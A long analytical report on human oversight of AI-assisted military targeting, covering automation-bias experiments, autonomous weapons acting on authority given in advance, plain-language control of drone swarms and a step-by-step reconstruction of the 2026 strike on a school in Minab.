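More time helps only if people use it to find mistakes. People show *automation bias* when they rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on the pipe lorry because the software labelled it a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, such as by overlooking a real launcher that has no yellow box around it. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement.

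Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds to look and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch.

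Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their reliance on the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. Those who knew the least switched about 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those who knew the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make some officers trust it more than they should.

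The description of the adviser also affected people's decisions. When the researchers said the adviser was still in testing, people switched more often when advised by an AI than by a human analyst. When they said the adviser had been through extensive testing and training, the human analyst had more influence.

However, switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. These participants could barely tell the aircraft apart, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would have averaged 2.5, so it was sensible to listen to an adviser who claimed to know. The study is therefore good evidence that knowledge of AI changes how much people rely on it, but weak evidence of how often a trained analyst would accept a false label.

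### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on a decision closer to the one on the coast. Participants looked at uncertain images, judged whether they showed enemy fighters or civilians, and decided whether to kill. A robot then gave its opinion. It disagreed at random, so its disagreement contained no information. Participants still changed their identifications and decisions most of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and participants trusted a more human-like robot only modestly more.

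An invented example shows why following random advice does so much damage. Suppose people are right in 700 of 1,000 first answers, and the robot disagrees with half of them, 350 right and 150 wrong. People switch to the robot's answer in 60 per cent of those cases. They abandon 210 right answers and correct 90 wrong ones, so they end up with 580 right instead of the 700 they would have had if they had ignored the robot.

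No army would knowingly buy software that disagrees at random, and if the adviser had been reliable, giving way to it would usually have improved the participants' scores. The participants also knew that nobody would die. But people in a real operations centre would probably give up their own reading of an unclear picture just as easily, even when deciding whether to kill someone. That is a worry wherever the software is weaker than its users believe, for example after a move from desert to jungle.

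In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, participants who received moral advice from a robot often doubted it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

But people are not always good at reporting what influenced them, and several of these participants willingly accepted facts from the machine but rejected its moral judgements. One called it "useful for intel". On the coast, the software labels the vehicle a launcher and leaves the officer to judge whether killing the driver is right. An officer who would never take moral advice from a computer could still accept a mistaken label and reason carefully from it to the wrong decision.

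### Cadets at West Point

Evidence from people in uniform is scarce. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were of similar age and had also attended university. The main comparison covered only advice from the AI, and only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

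The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less often than the public did, in 3.9 per cent of these rounds against 9 per cent. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. They then estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The gap between the two groups is clear, although the true figure for cadets is uncertain because there were so few of them.

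Cadets also paid more attention than the young civilians to how well the researchers said the adviser had been tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human or AI. The civilians barely distinguished between the two levels of testing. The cadets' response is encouraging because it suggests that officers will use information about a system's reliability if they have it. For Maven's recognition models, as described earlier, little of that information is public, and some of it is out of date.

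The paper also reports that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. This probably overstates how often cadets discarded good advice, because the figure seems to include many rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the AI's and there was nothing to change. The figure for the public rests on 1,592 rounds. If 702 people each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the test involved an AI, about 1,560 rounds would have included AI advice of any kind, so the total seems to cover all of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

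It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may have helped, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need less advice. The cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this three-year gap matters little, but concede that it must account for some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

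The test differs from a real approval in ways that mostly flatter the reviewer:

- **Order.** Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. An approver usually sees the yellow box and its label first, and may never form an independent view.
- **Frequency of errors.** The AI was wrong about half the time, so participants had many chances to learn to doubt it.
- **Conditions.** Cadets took a survey of about 12 minutes for a small amount of course credit. They were not at the end of a night shift with 400 targets behind them.
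- **Type of error.** Nobody had to notice something that the AI had missed, so the test contained no errors of omission.

A real approver also has some advantages over the cadets, including more than 10 seconds for most targets, colleagues to ask, and years of experience. The cadets' result is good evidence that people with military education do not inevitably follow a machine. But no one should use the 8 per cent figure to estimate how many wrong strikes a commander would approve.

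### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, dismissed its output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The official US investigation's account is slightly less clear-cut. It found that the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In both accounts, the crew had more accurate information available than they acted on.

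During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automatic tracking and in the system for recognising friendly aircraft, and also to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews' trust in the machine was therefore partly Army policy, and more sceptical crews might not have saved the airmen if the procedures had stayed the same. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing orders tell staff to trust current software more than it deserves, the fault lies with whoever wrote the orders.

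Neither trusting the machine nor trusting oneself would have been the right rule in all these cases, because the *Vincennes* crew needed to believe their equipment and the Patriot crews needed to doubt theirs. All of them had very little time and thought that an aircraft or missile was about to attack. Supervisors of such fast systems have a few seconds to step in, according to *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. An officer deciding about a parked vehicle usually has minutes and is not personally under attack, so these accidents are a poor guide to how often that officer would make a mistake. They are better evidence of how fear affects the way people read a screen, and the officer on the coast may feel some of that fear for the ships within the launcher's range.

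### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who reject 60 per cent of the wrong ones let 20 through, and reviewers who reject 20 per cent let 40 through, but both groups can truthfully report that a human approved every strike.

Better software leaves fewer errors to catch, but it also tends to make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has found 200 labels in a row correct will probably check the next one less carefully.

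| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Let through by reviewers who catch 60% | Let through by reviewers who catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 |

If engineers halve the number of errors from 50 to 25, but the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent as a result, 20 wrong strikes still go ahead, the same number as before. If the engineers cut errors to 10, only eight go ahead, even at the lower catch rate. Better software can therefore make the whole process safer even if reviewers become less careful. But the reviewers are then stopping only two wrong strikes, and they will be out of practice if the software suddenly gets worse because the weather changes or the enemy tries a new disguise.

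Boredom isn't the only reason. The arithmetic that made most of the launcher alarms false applies to reviewers' doubts too. Suppose a reviewer objects to 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and also to 10 per cent of the right ones. With 50 errors in 1,000, that makes

50 × 0.60 = 30 justified objections and 950 × 0.10 = 95 unjustified ones.

About 24 per cent of the objections are justified. With only 10 errors in 1,000, there are 6 justified objections and 99 unjustified ones, so fewer than 6 per cent are justified. The reviewer's eyesight and judgement are the same in both cases. In the second case, however, colleagues will learn that the reviewer's objections nearly always waste time, and the reviewer may well learn it too. It then becomes reasonable to make a habit of giving the software the benefit of the doubt, but this habit lets the last few errors through.

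Approvers also learn little from the errors they miss. Participants in the aircraft tests were told immediately whether each practice answer was right, but an approver might not learn of a mistake for weeks, or ever, because a strike on the wrong vehicle can look the same as a strike on the right one.

People catch some machine errors well. Probasco reports that soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The error affected many images, so the soldiers had many chances to see it, and nothing irreversible depended on any one image. The pipe lorry will probably appear only once, so the person approving would have just one chance to catch that error.

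Adding reviewers, like adding sensors, helps much less if they make the same errors. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 of the 50 errors. A second person who independently catches 60 per cent of those would leave 8, but one who reads the first reviewer's summary and looks at the same yellow box might leave close to 20. An analyst, a lawyer, a commander and a pilot can all handle the same target while only the analyst examines the vehicle.

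### The admiral and the witnesses

During the Iran war, Cooper promised that humans would make the final decisions, and confirmed that US forces were using AI to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". On who has authority, the promise fits Probasco's account of Maven, in which the chain of command approves each request to strike. A force that keeps the promise can't let Maven order strikes by itself.

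Critics mostly accept that a person gives the approval, but they dispute its value. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mysyshyn doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. Mysyshyn said that in many cases the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

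Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI compresses the kill chain, it becomes difficult to establish afterwards whether any meaningful human discernment took place before a strike. This is a problem for commanders too, because an officer who examined the vehicle carefully may have no evidence of it except a record of when they clicked to approve the strike.

JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports that more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in kill chains and rejected "human in the loop" arrangements as a safeguard in a June 2026 joint statement. The statement is included in the record of the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

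Another witness, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to consider more than how autonomous a system is. Chapa thought they should also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails where a force will use it, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Statistical software can give a very different answer after a small change in its input. On the coast, a shadow across the netting might reduce an 80 per cent match to 40 per cent, and an approver who sees only a single score cannot tell how easily it could change.

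Mysyshyn is right that an approval proves little. The experiments show that people sometimes adopt a machine's mistakes, and at a high enough pace nobody could check much. But the experiments don't show that approvers in real operations centres are failing, and the cadets' results give some reason to think trained people can do better than the public. Finding out how well real approvers do would take records of what they looked at, what they refused and whether they were right to refuse.

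A count of refusals would not show how many wrong strikes an officer stops. The reviewer in the earlier example refused 125 of 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 were wrong and 95 were right. An officer who refused 125 at random, to look conscientious, would have the same total but would stop only about six of the 50 wrong strikes. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to find out what a sample of the targets really were, including some that the officers approved and nobody complained about.

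## Weapons that act on authority given in advance

Under *advance authorisation*, a commander permits a weapon to attack before anyone knows which object it will hit. The permission has limits, such as the type of target, the area and the time. Within those limits, the weapon attacks whatever its software matches to the description, and nobody approves the individual strike. By contrast, an officer who approves a strike on the vehicle near the coast, even in a hurry, is deciding about that particular vehicle.

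For decades, armed forces have used weapons that act on authority given in advance. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists missiles that home in on enemy radars, anti-tank missiles, and a long-range anti-ship missile that can select one ship from a group. Early designs were fairly simple and did narrow jobs. Better recognition software lets a force send a weapon out for longer, with a looser description of what to attack.

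### Five settings

Suppose the commander on the coast expects jamming and sends a small armed drone that can circle for hours and then dive onto a target. Somebody sets its limits before launch:

- **Target type.** The order says "missile launcher". In the drone, this becomes a category in the recognition software and a minimum score, say 90 per cent.
- **Area.** The drone may attack inside a square 2 kilometres by 2, minus a circle around the houses. The vehicle is 300 metres from them, so a circle with a radius of 200 metres leaves it open to attack and one of 400 metres protects it.
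- **Duration.** The permission lasts 20 minutes from the drone's arrival. After that it has to fly home or ditch in the sea.
- **Number of engagements.** A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once, but a boat with several missiles needs an explicit limit.
- **Conditions for stopping.** These might include a recall signal, a person in view or the loss of satellite navigation.

The drone's software settles the rest: whether an object counts as a launcher, which of two matches to attack, and when.

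Some of these limits are more dependable than others. A clock enforces the time limit. The area limit depends on the drone's navigation, which jamming can disrupt. The limit on target type depends on recognition software, and no analyst is there to catch its mistakes. The rule "stop if a person is in view" has the same weakness, because it works only if the software detects the person.

### How a permission ages

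The longer the gap between the last human look and the strike, the more the scene can change. The table shows how far people and vehicles could travel in that time at a steady speed along a straight road.

| Time since the last human look | Family on foot (5 km/h) | Civilian convoy (40 km/h) | The vehicle itself (50 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.3 km | 2.7 km | 3.3 km |
| 10 minutes | 0.8 km | 6.7 km | 8.3 km |
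| 30 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km | 25 km |
| 2 hours | 10 km | 80 km | 100 km |

A family can walk the 300 metres from the houses to the vehicle in 3.6 minutes, so even the rocket battery, which takes 4 minutes, could hit people who were at home when the officer approved the strike. Ordinary approvals can also be out of date when the weapon hits, but usually only by minutes. Two hours after approval, a convoy that had been 80 kilometres away, and that nobody at headquarters had any reason to look for, could be driving past the launcher.

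A larger area or a longer search also exposes more vehicles to the software's mistakes. Suppose the launcher has already left. The square of 4 square kilometres holds 10 other vehicles, and one more drives in every minute. A square with sides twice as long holds 40, and two more drive in every minute because its boundary is twice as long. The software wrongly matches 1 per cent of the vehicles it examines, a fifth of the rate for the program in the earlier example.

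| Area and search time | Vehicles examined | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km², 20 minutes | 30 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 16 km², 20 minutes | 80 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 4 km², 3 hours | 190 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 16 km², 3 hours | 400 | 4.0 | 98% |

Of the 400 vehicles in the last row, only 40 were in the area when the search began, so the officer who set the limits can't have seen the other 360 there. A limit of one engagement means that the drone hits at most one of them, but it doesn't make that first mistake less likely. Better recognition would reduce that risk. If the software wrongly matched only 1 vehicle in 10,000, the chance of a false match in the last row would fall to about 4 per cent.

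### Automatic air defence

A missile that skims the waves at 300 metres a second comes over a ship's horizon about 100 seconds before impact. Many ships carry a short-range gun as a last defence, such as the US Phalanx, and if it opens fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, 5 seconds remain. Because time is so short, crews can switch their defences to an automatic mode. They first enter rules, called *doctrine statements* on the US Navy's Aegis ships, about an object's speed, height, heading and distance. The system then fires at any tracked object that fits the rules.

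An operator can order the system to hold fire, but 5 seconds is barely enough to notice that something is wrong. The crew's important judgement comes earlier, when they decide whether to turn on the automatic mode and which rules it will follow. They can also turn it off once the danger has passed, which keeps the period of automatic operation short.

The target type is unusually easy to define here because airliners do not fly towards warships 5 metres above the sea. There are also rarely any houses in the line of fire. Even so, the wrong object can meet the rules for firing. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in an automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. A rule against firing towards the battleship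 would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the Phalanx from firing at any missile coming from that side.

Land batteries have more kinds of objects to tell apart, because friendly jets and airliners may be in the same airspace as incoming missiles. A crew can limit the automatic mode to objects that fall like ballistic missiles and require a person's approval for anything that flies like an aircraft. The Patriot errors of 2003 show that this works only if the software classifies each object correctly.

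Attack drones put pressure on crews through their numbers. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 10 minutes to cover 30 kilometres, which gives a person plenty of time to look at it. But if 60 drones arrive together, one operator has 10 seconds for each. Drones also fly at about the speed of a light aircraft, so a rule based on speed can no longer keep civilians safe.

### When jamming cuts the link

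Many attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera. If jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre, the drone may miss. Ukrainian firms therefore sell software that completes the attack on its own, which the industry calls "last mile" autonomy. According to Wood and colleagues, the manufacturer TAF Drones advertises a module that can do this even if the target is moving.

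How much human judgement remains depends on what the pilot did before losing the link. Suppose the pilot has already marked a particular lorry on the screen. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 50 metres. The last human look at the target is therefore much more recent than for the ship's cruise missile, which takes 10 minutes. The main risk is that the software loses the lorry behind a bus and follows the bus instead.

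The case is different if the pilot has not marked a target and the drone starts to search for anything that resembles a lorry. Losing the link then gives the drone permission to choose a target just when nobody can withdraw that permission. A commander could instead require the drone to turn back when the link fails, but the enemy could then stop every attack with a jammer.

Larger machines have similar software. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* that the Sea Baby, an attack boat built by Ukraine's security service, is mainly remote-controlled but can navigate and target by itself when jamming interferes. Its stated range is 1,500 kilometres, so a boat that loses contact early could travel a long way on the instructions it already had. Some of the small drones it carries trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so a pilot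 can keep control of them as far as the cable reaches.

In an emergency, South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a fixed target without its operator. Its developers trained the software on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues point out that these would last less than ten hours if played as a film, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison understates the training set, because well-chosen still pictures vary far more than consecutive frames. But neither figure shows how many of the images contain civilian vehicles, and the software would need such images to tell a lorry carrying pipes from a tank.

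Wood and colleagues consider the problems with weapons of this limited autonomy to be mostly about reliability and mistakes in targeting. That seems right for a drone that pursues a marked lorry, but if the drone picks the lorry itself, somebody also has to answer for the choice of that lorry over the others.

### Mines, torpedoes and underwater drones

Sea mines acted on authority given in advance long before weapons contained computers. A modern mine can lie on the seabed and sense the noise, magnetism or pressure of a passing ship. Before laying it, a navy can choose which of these set it off, how many ships to let pass and when the mine becomes harmless. CAPTOR, a US design from the Cold War, held a torpedo in a moored capsule and released it when its software classified a sound as a submarine's.

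Mines are so hard to judge in advance because they stay active for a long time. If 20 merchant ships a day pass through a strait, a mine that stays active for 90 days will sense 1,800 of them. With a false match rate of one in a thousand, a tenth of the rate in the coastal example, the expected number of mistakes would still be 1.8. The navy that laid the mine can't easily check on it or deactivate it, because so little data gets through seawater.

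A submarine's crew can steer many torpedoes through a wire that trails behind them. If the wire breaks, the torpedo's own sonar guides it. A torpedo travelling at 50 knots takes 13 minutes to cover 20 kilometres. In that time, a merchant ship travelling at 15 knots moves 6 kilometres, which could bring it between the torpedo and its target.

Underwater drones are much slower. They generally cruise at 5 to 10 knots to save battery power, according to Furgolle's January 2026 study for Ifri. At 5 knots, a drone takes almost 11 hours to reach an area 100 kilometres away. If it receives orders only at launch, they are almost 11 hours old when it arrives, and a merchant ship that was 300 kilometres away at launch could have reached the area by then.

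Furgolle finds that even the more advanced of these drones still mostly follow prewritten programs. They can adjust their route and avoid obstacles, but only within parameters people have set. Navies use them mainly for surveillance and for dealing with mines. Many of the largest models are demonstrators or in early trials, and nobody has shown how well they would perform in combat. Furgolle thinks the move to real autonomy has scarcely begun and depends on whether AI agents prove good at combining data, learning and deciding in such murky surroundings. AI has advanced quickly since January, but the drones still have to operate in equally opaque water.

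Machines with one narrow task are more advanced. Furgolle cites the F21, a French torpedo, as evidence that specialised weapons can have increasingly capable tactical software. Finding a moored submarine in a known port takes far less target recognition than identifying one at sea. Ukraine struck a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk on 15 December 2025, probably with a submerged drone.

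More autonomy could also produce underwater weapons that wait for targets, much as the drone in the coastal example circles over the road. Furgolle thinks navies would then have to rethink the submarine threat. Such a weapon could threaten merchant ships as well as warships, and would be hardest to detect near coasts, where there is more background noise. That noise would probably also make it harder for its sensors to tell one ship from another. Furgolle expects careful navies to fit drones with devices for recovery or self-destruction, mainly to protect other ships and keep technology out of enemy hands. The same device could enforce a time limit on an attack.

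### Commanding many drones in plain language

A group of drones can make more attacks than its commander allowed if its members lose contact with one another. Suppose a commander allows a group of 12 to make two attacks, and jamming then blocks their communications. If each drone may attack until it receives word of two strikes, the group could make 12. The commander can prevent this by giving permission to only two particular drones before launch, but neither attack can happen if those two crash. Wood and colleagues ask what an armed drone does after it loses contact with its group. They add that people may be unable to follow a swarm's "reasoning" well enough to supervise it.

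The US military has experimented with groups of robots for over a decade. The Navy's SWARM event used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of drones from different makers. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) specifies voice, text and touch as ways to give orders. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

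The Pentagon's drone swarm contest had five phases over six months, and the later ones included finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Several defence officials wanted language models only to translate commands, not to control the drones. OpenAI accepted a similar limit, according to people familiar with the plan cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). They say its technology would turn spoken orders into digital instructions but would have no part in targeting authority. SpaceX and xAI reportedly worked on the whole project. Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, although its entry had advanced (Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026)).

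A model that only translates a commander's order can still set one of the five limits. If the commander on the coast says, "Watch the road until dusk, hit any launcher and stay clear of the houses," the software has to turn "dusk" into a time and "clear" into a distance. The drones may attack the vehicle if it chooses 200 metres, but not if it chooses 400. The commander can take that decision back if the software shows the numbers and draws the area on a map, and no drone moves until the commander confirms them.

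A model that runs the mission as well as translating the order has more room to interpret that order. Davidovic raised the same worry about agents in data fusion. Davidovic cites the prize as evidence of where the Pentagon is heading, and thinks language-model agents are the obvious way, and maybe the only way, to direct many drones in plain language. OpenAI's reported role suggests an alternative, in which the model translates the order once and ordinary code carries it out.

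The contest has taken longer than six months. On 19 November the Pentagon said the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the contest ended (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026)).

Fighter aircraft are moving in the same direction. Wood and colleagues describe drones, such as Boeing's Ghost Bat, that are meant to fly as "wingmen" under a human pilot's orders. They worry that the pilot will have too many machines to direct, and that others will come to see the pilot as slowing the fight down.

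### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, and that a one-page memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as its start date. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this rank, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation passes.

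The memo describes the mission as building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange". The wording Vincent quotes doesn't cover who will set the limits on what these machines attack, though a one-page memo may not be the place for that. A single command could write common settings and test them properly, so that "launcher" meant the same thing on a Navy boat as on an Army drone, but it could also give every service the same badly chosen default.

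### Whether setting limits is enough

Setting good limits in advance takes human judgement, and may be a better use of it than a hurried approval. The evening before, a commander can consult a lawyer, study the map and ask how the software copes with pipe lorries, whereas someone approving strikes at the pace of the Iran war might have 86 seconds. Wood and colleagues suggest that people leaving decisions to a machine may be less of a problem with autonomous weapons than with software that recommends targets, though autonomous weapons bring other serious risks. One reason could be that commanders who launch an autonomous weapon know that nobody will check its choice of target. Davidovic notes that the demand in international talks has mostly been for human judgement when a force deploys a weapon, or earlier, which isn't the same as approval of every strike.

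One objection to giving authority in advance is that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage for a target that nobody has identified. Suppose a commander expects ten launchers to appear during the day and estimates an average of half a civilian death per strike. Nine launchers might stand alone, and the tenth might be beside a bus with five people on board. The average is correct, but an officer watching the tenth launcher would probably wait for the bus to leave. The military advantage can also change. If the ships that the launchers threaten sail out of range at noon, destroying a launcher at one o'clock achieves much less, but the strike is just as dangerous to people nearby.

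A commander can partly address this problem by setting stricter limits, such as forbidding an attack if another vehicle is within 100 metres. That would protect the bus if the software detected it. But such rules cover only dangers that somebody foresaw, and each one lets some real launchers escape.

The case for relying on limits set in advance is strongest when everything that could fit them is much alike. Missiles attacking a warship at sea are the clearest example, because each approaching missile calls for nearly the same decision. The case is also good for a drone finishing an attack on a lorry that its pilot marked half a minute earlier, or for a short search for a known enemy radar far from any town. It is weaker for attacks on vehicles on roads near villages and for mines laid in shipping lanes, where the surroundings keep changing. It is weakest when the targets are people, because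 whether an attack is lawful can depend on what they are doing at that moment, and they may be trying to surrender.

For the vehicle on the coast, a commander with a working video link has little reason to give up the final check of the target. If jamming cuts the link, a 20-minute search over 4 square kilometres is much easier to justify than a three-hour search over 16 square kilometres. Even the short search has a 26 per cent chance of a false match at the error rate assumed above, so the commander would also need good evidence that the software can tell a launcher from a lorry carrying pipes.

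## The strike on a school in Minab, traced step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school building couldn't move, so US planners had years to find out what it was, whereas the vehicle near the coast could drive away within 20 minutes.

There is little doubt that the United States carried out the strike. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that accurate, guided weapons hit the site, which makes a stray missile unlikely. Admiral Cooper conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with a US missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse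 America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in June, "I don't think it was us."

How the building became a target is much less certain. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) appeared. Nearly everything known about what analysts and commanders did therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Many of their accounts agree, but some may come from the same few people.

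### The morning and the dead

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest account of the morning, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40, and school staff in Minab phoned parents to ask them to fetch their children. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged 6 and 7, who said their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

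Sources disagree about the number of missiles. Airwars (2026) counts at least two on the school and a pharmacy next to it, and a UN fact-finding mission also reports two. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes three. It says that the principal moved the children to a prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that room. If so, someone watching might have seen the damage from the first missile before the second hit. The Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school.

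Airwars compiled the best-supported death toll by identifying victims. It has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission also gives 157 dead and 123 children, though the two counts may not be independent. Shalev reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, and figures of 165 and 175 from the first weeks still circulate.

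### From naval building to school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers also took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, which does not affect their civilian status.

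The base itself was still there, less than 100 yards away according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. It was an obvious target for a force that wanted to stop Iran's navy from interfering with shipping.

People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still had the school building labelled as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used that data to create the coordinates. The *fix* step of the kill chain had produced an accurate position but an identity about ten years out of date. Better missile guidance would have made no difference, because the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen.

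### The note in another system

At least one analyst had noticed that the site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the note never reached commanders. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account.

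The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. The Decoder adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab site several more times after 2019, but nobody corrected the entry.

The public accounts don't explain how repeated reviews could miss a school. Reviewers may have checked only the base as a whole. They could then have correctly confirmed that the Guards' navy was still in Minab and renewed the entry without looking at each building. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the signs of a school were subtle from above, and that a reviewer who didn't compare new pictures with old ones had little reason to doubt the label. Iran's navy was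 also a low priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

The no-strike list is separate from the target database, so checking it could have revealed the mistake. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date and were updating it. That work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

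That probably overstates the effect of the cuts. The wrong label, the stranded note and several of the failed reviews predated them, as did a shortage of people who knew how to do the work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that even in 2017 he could barely find targeting specialists. The cuts removed people who might have found the error, but nobody can show that they would have checked this building in time.

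### Alerts before the war

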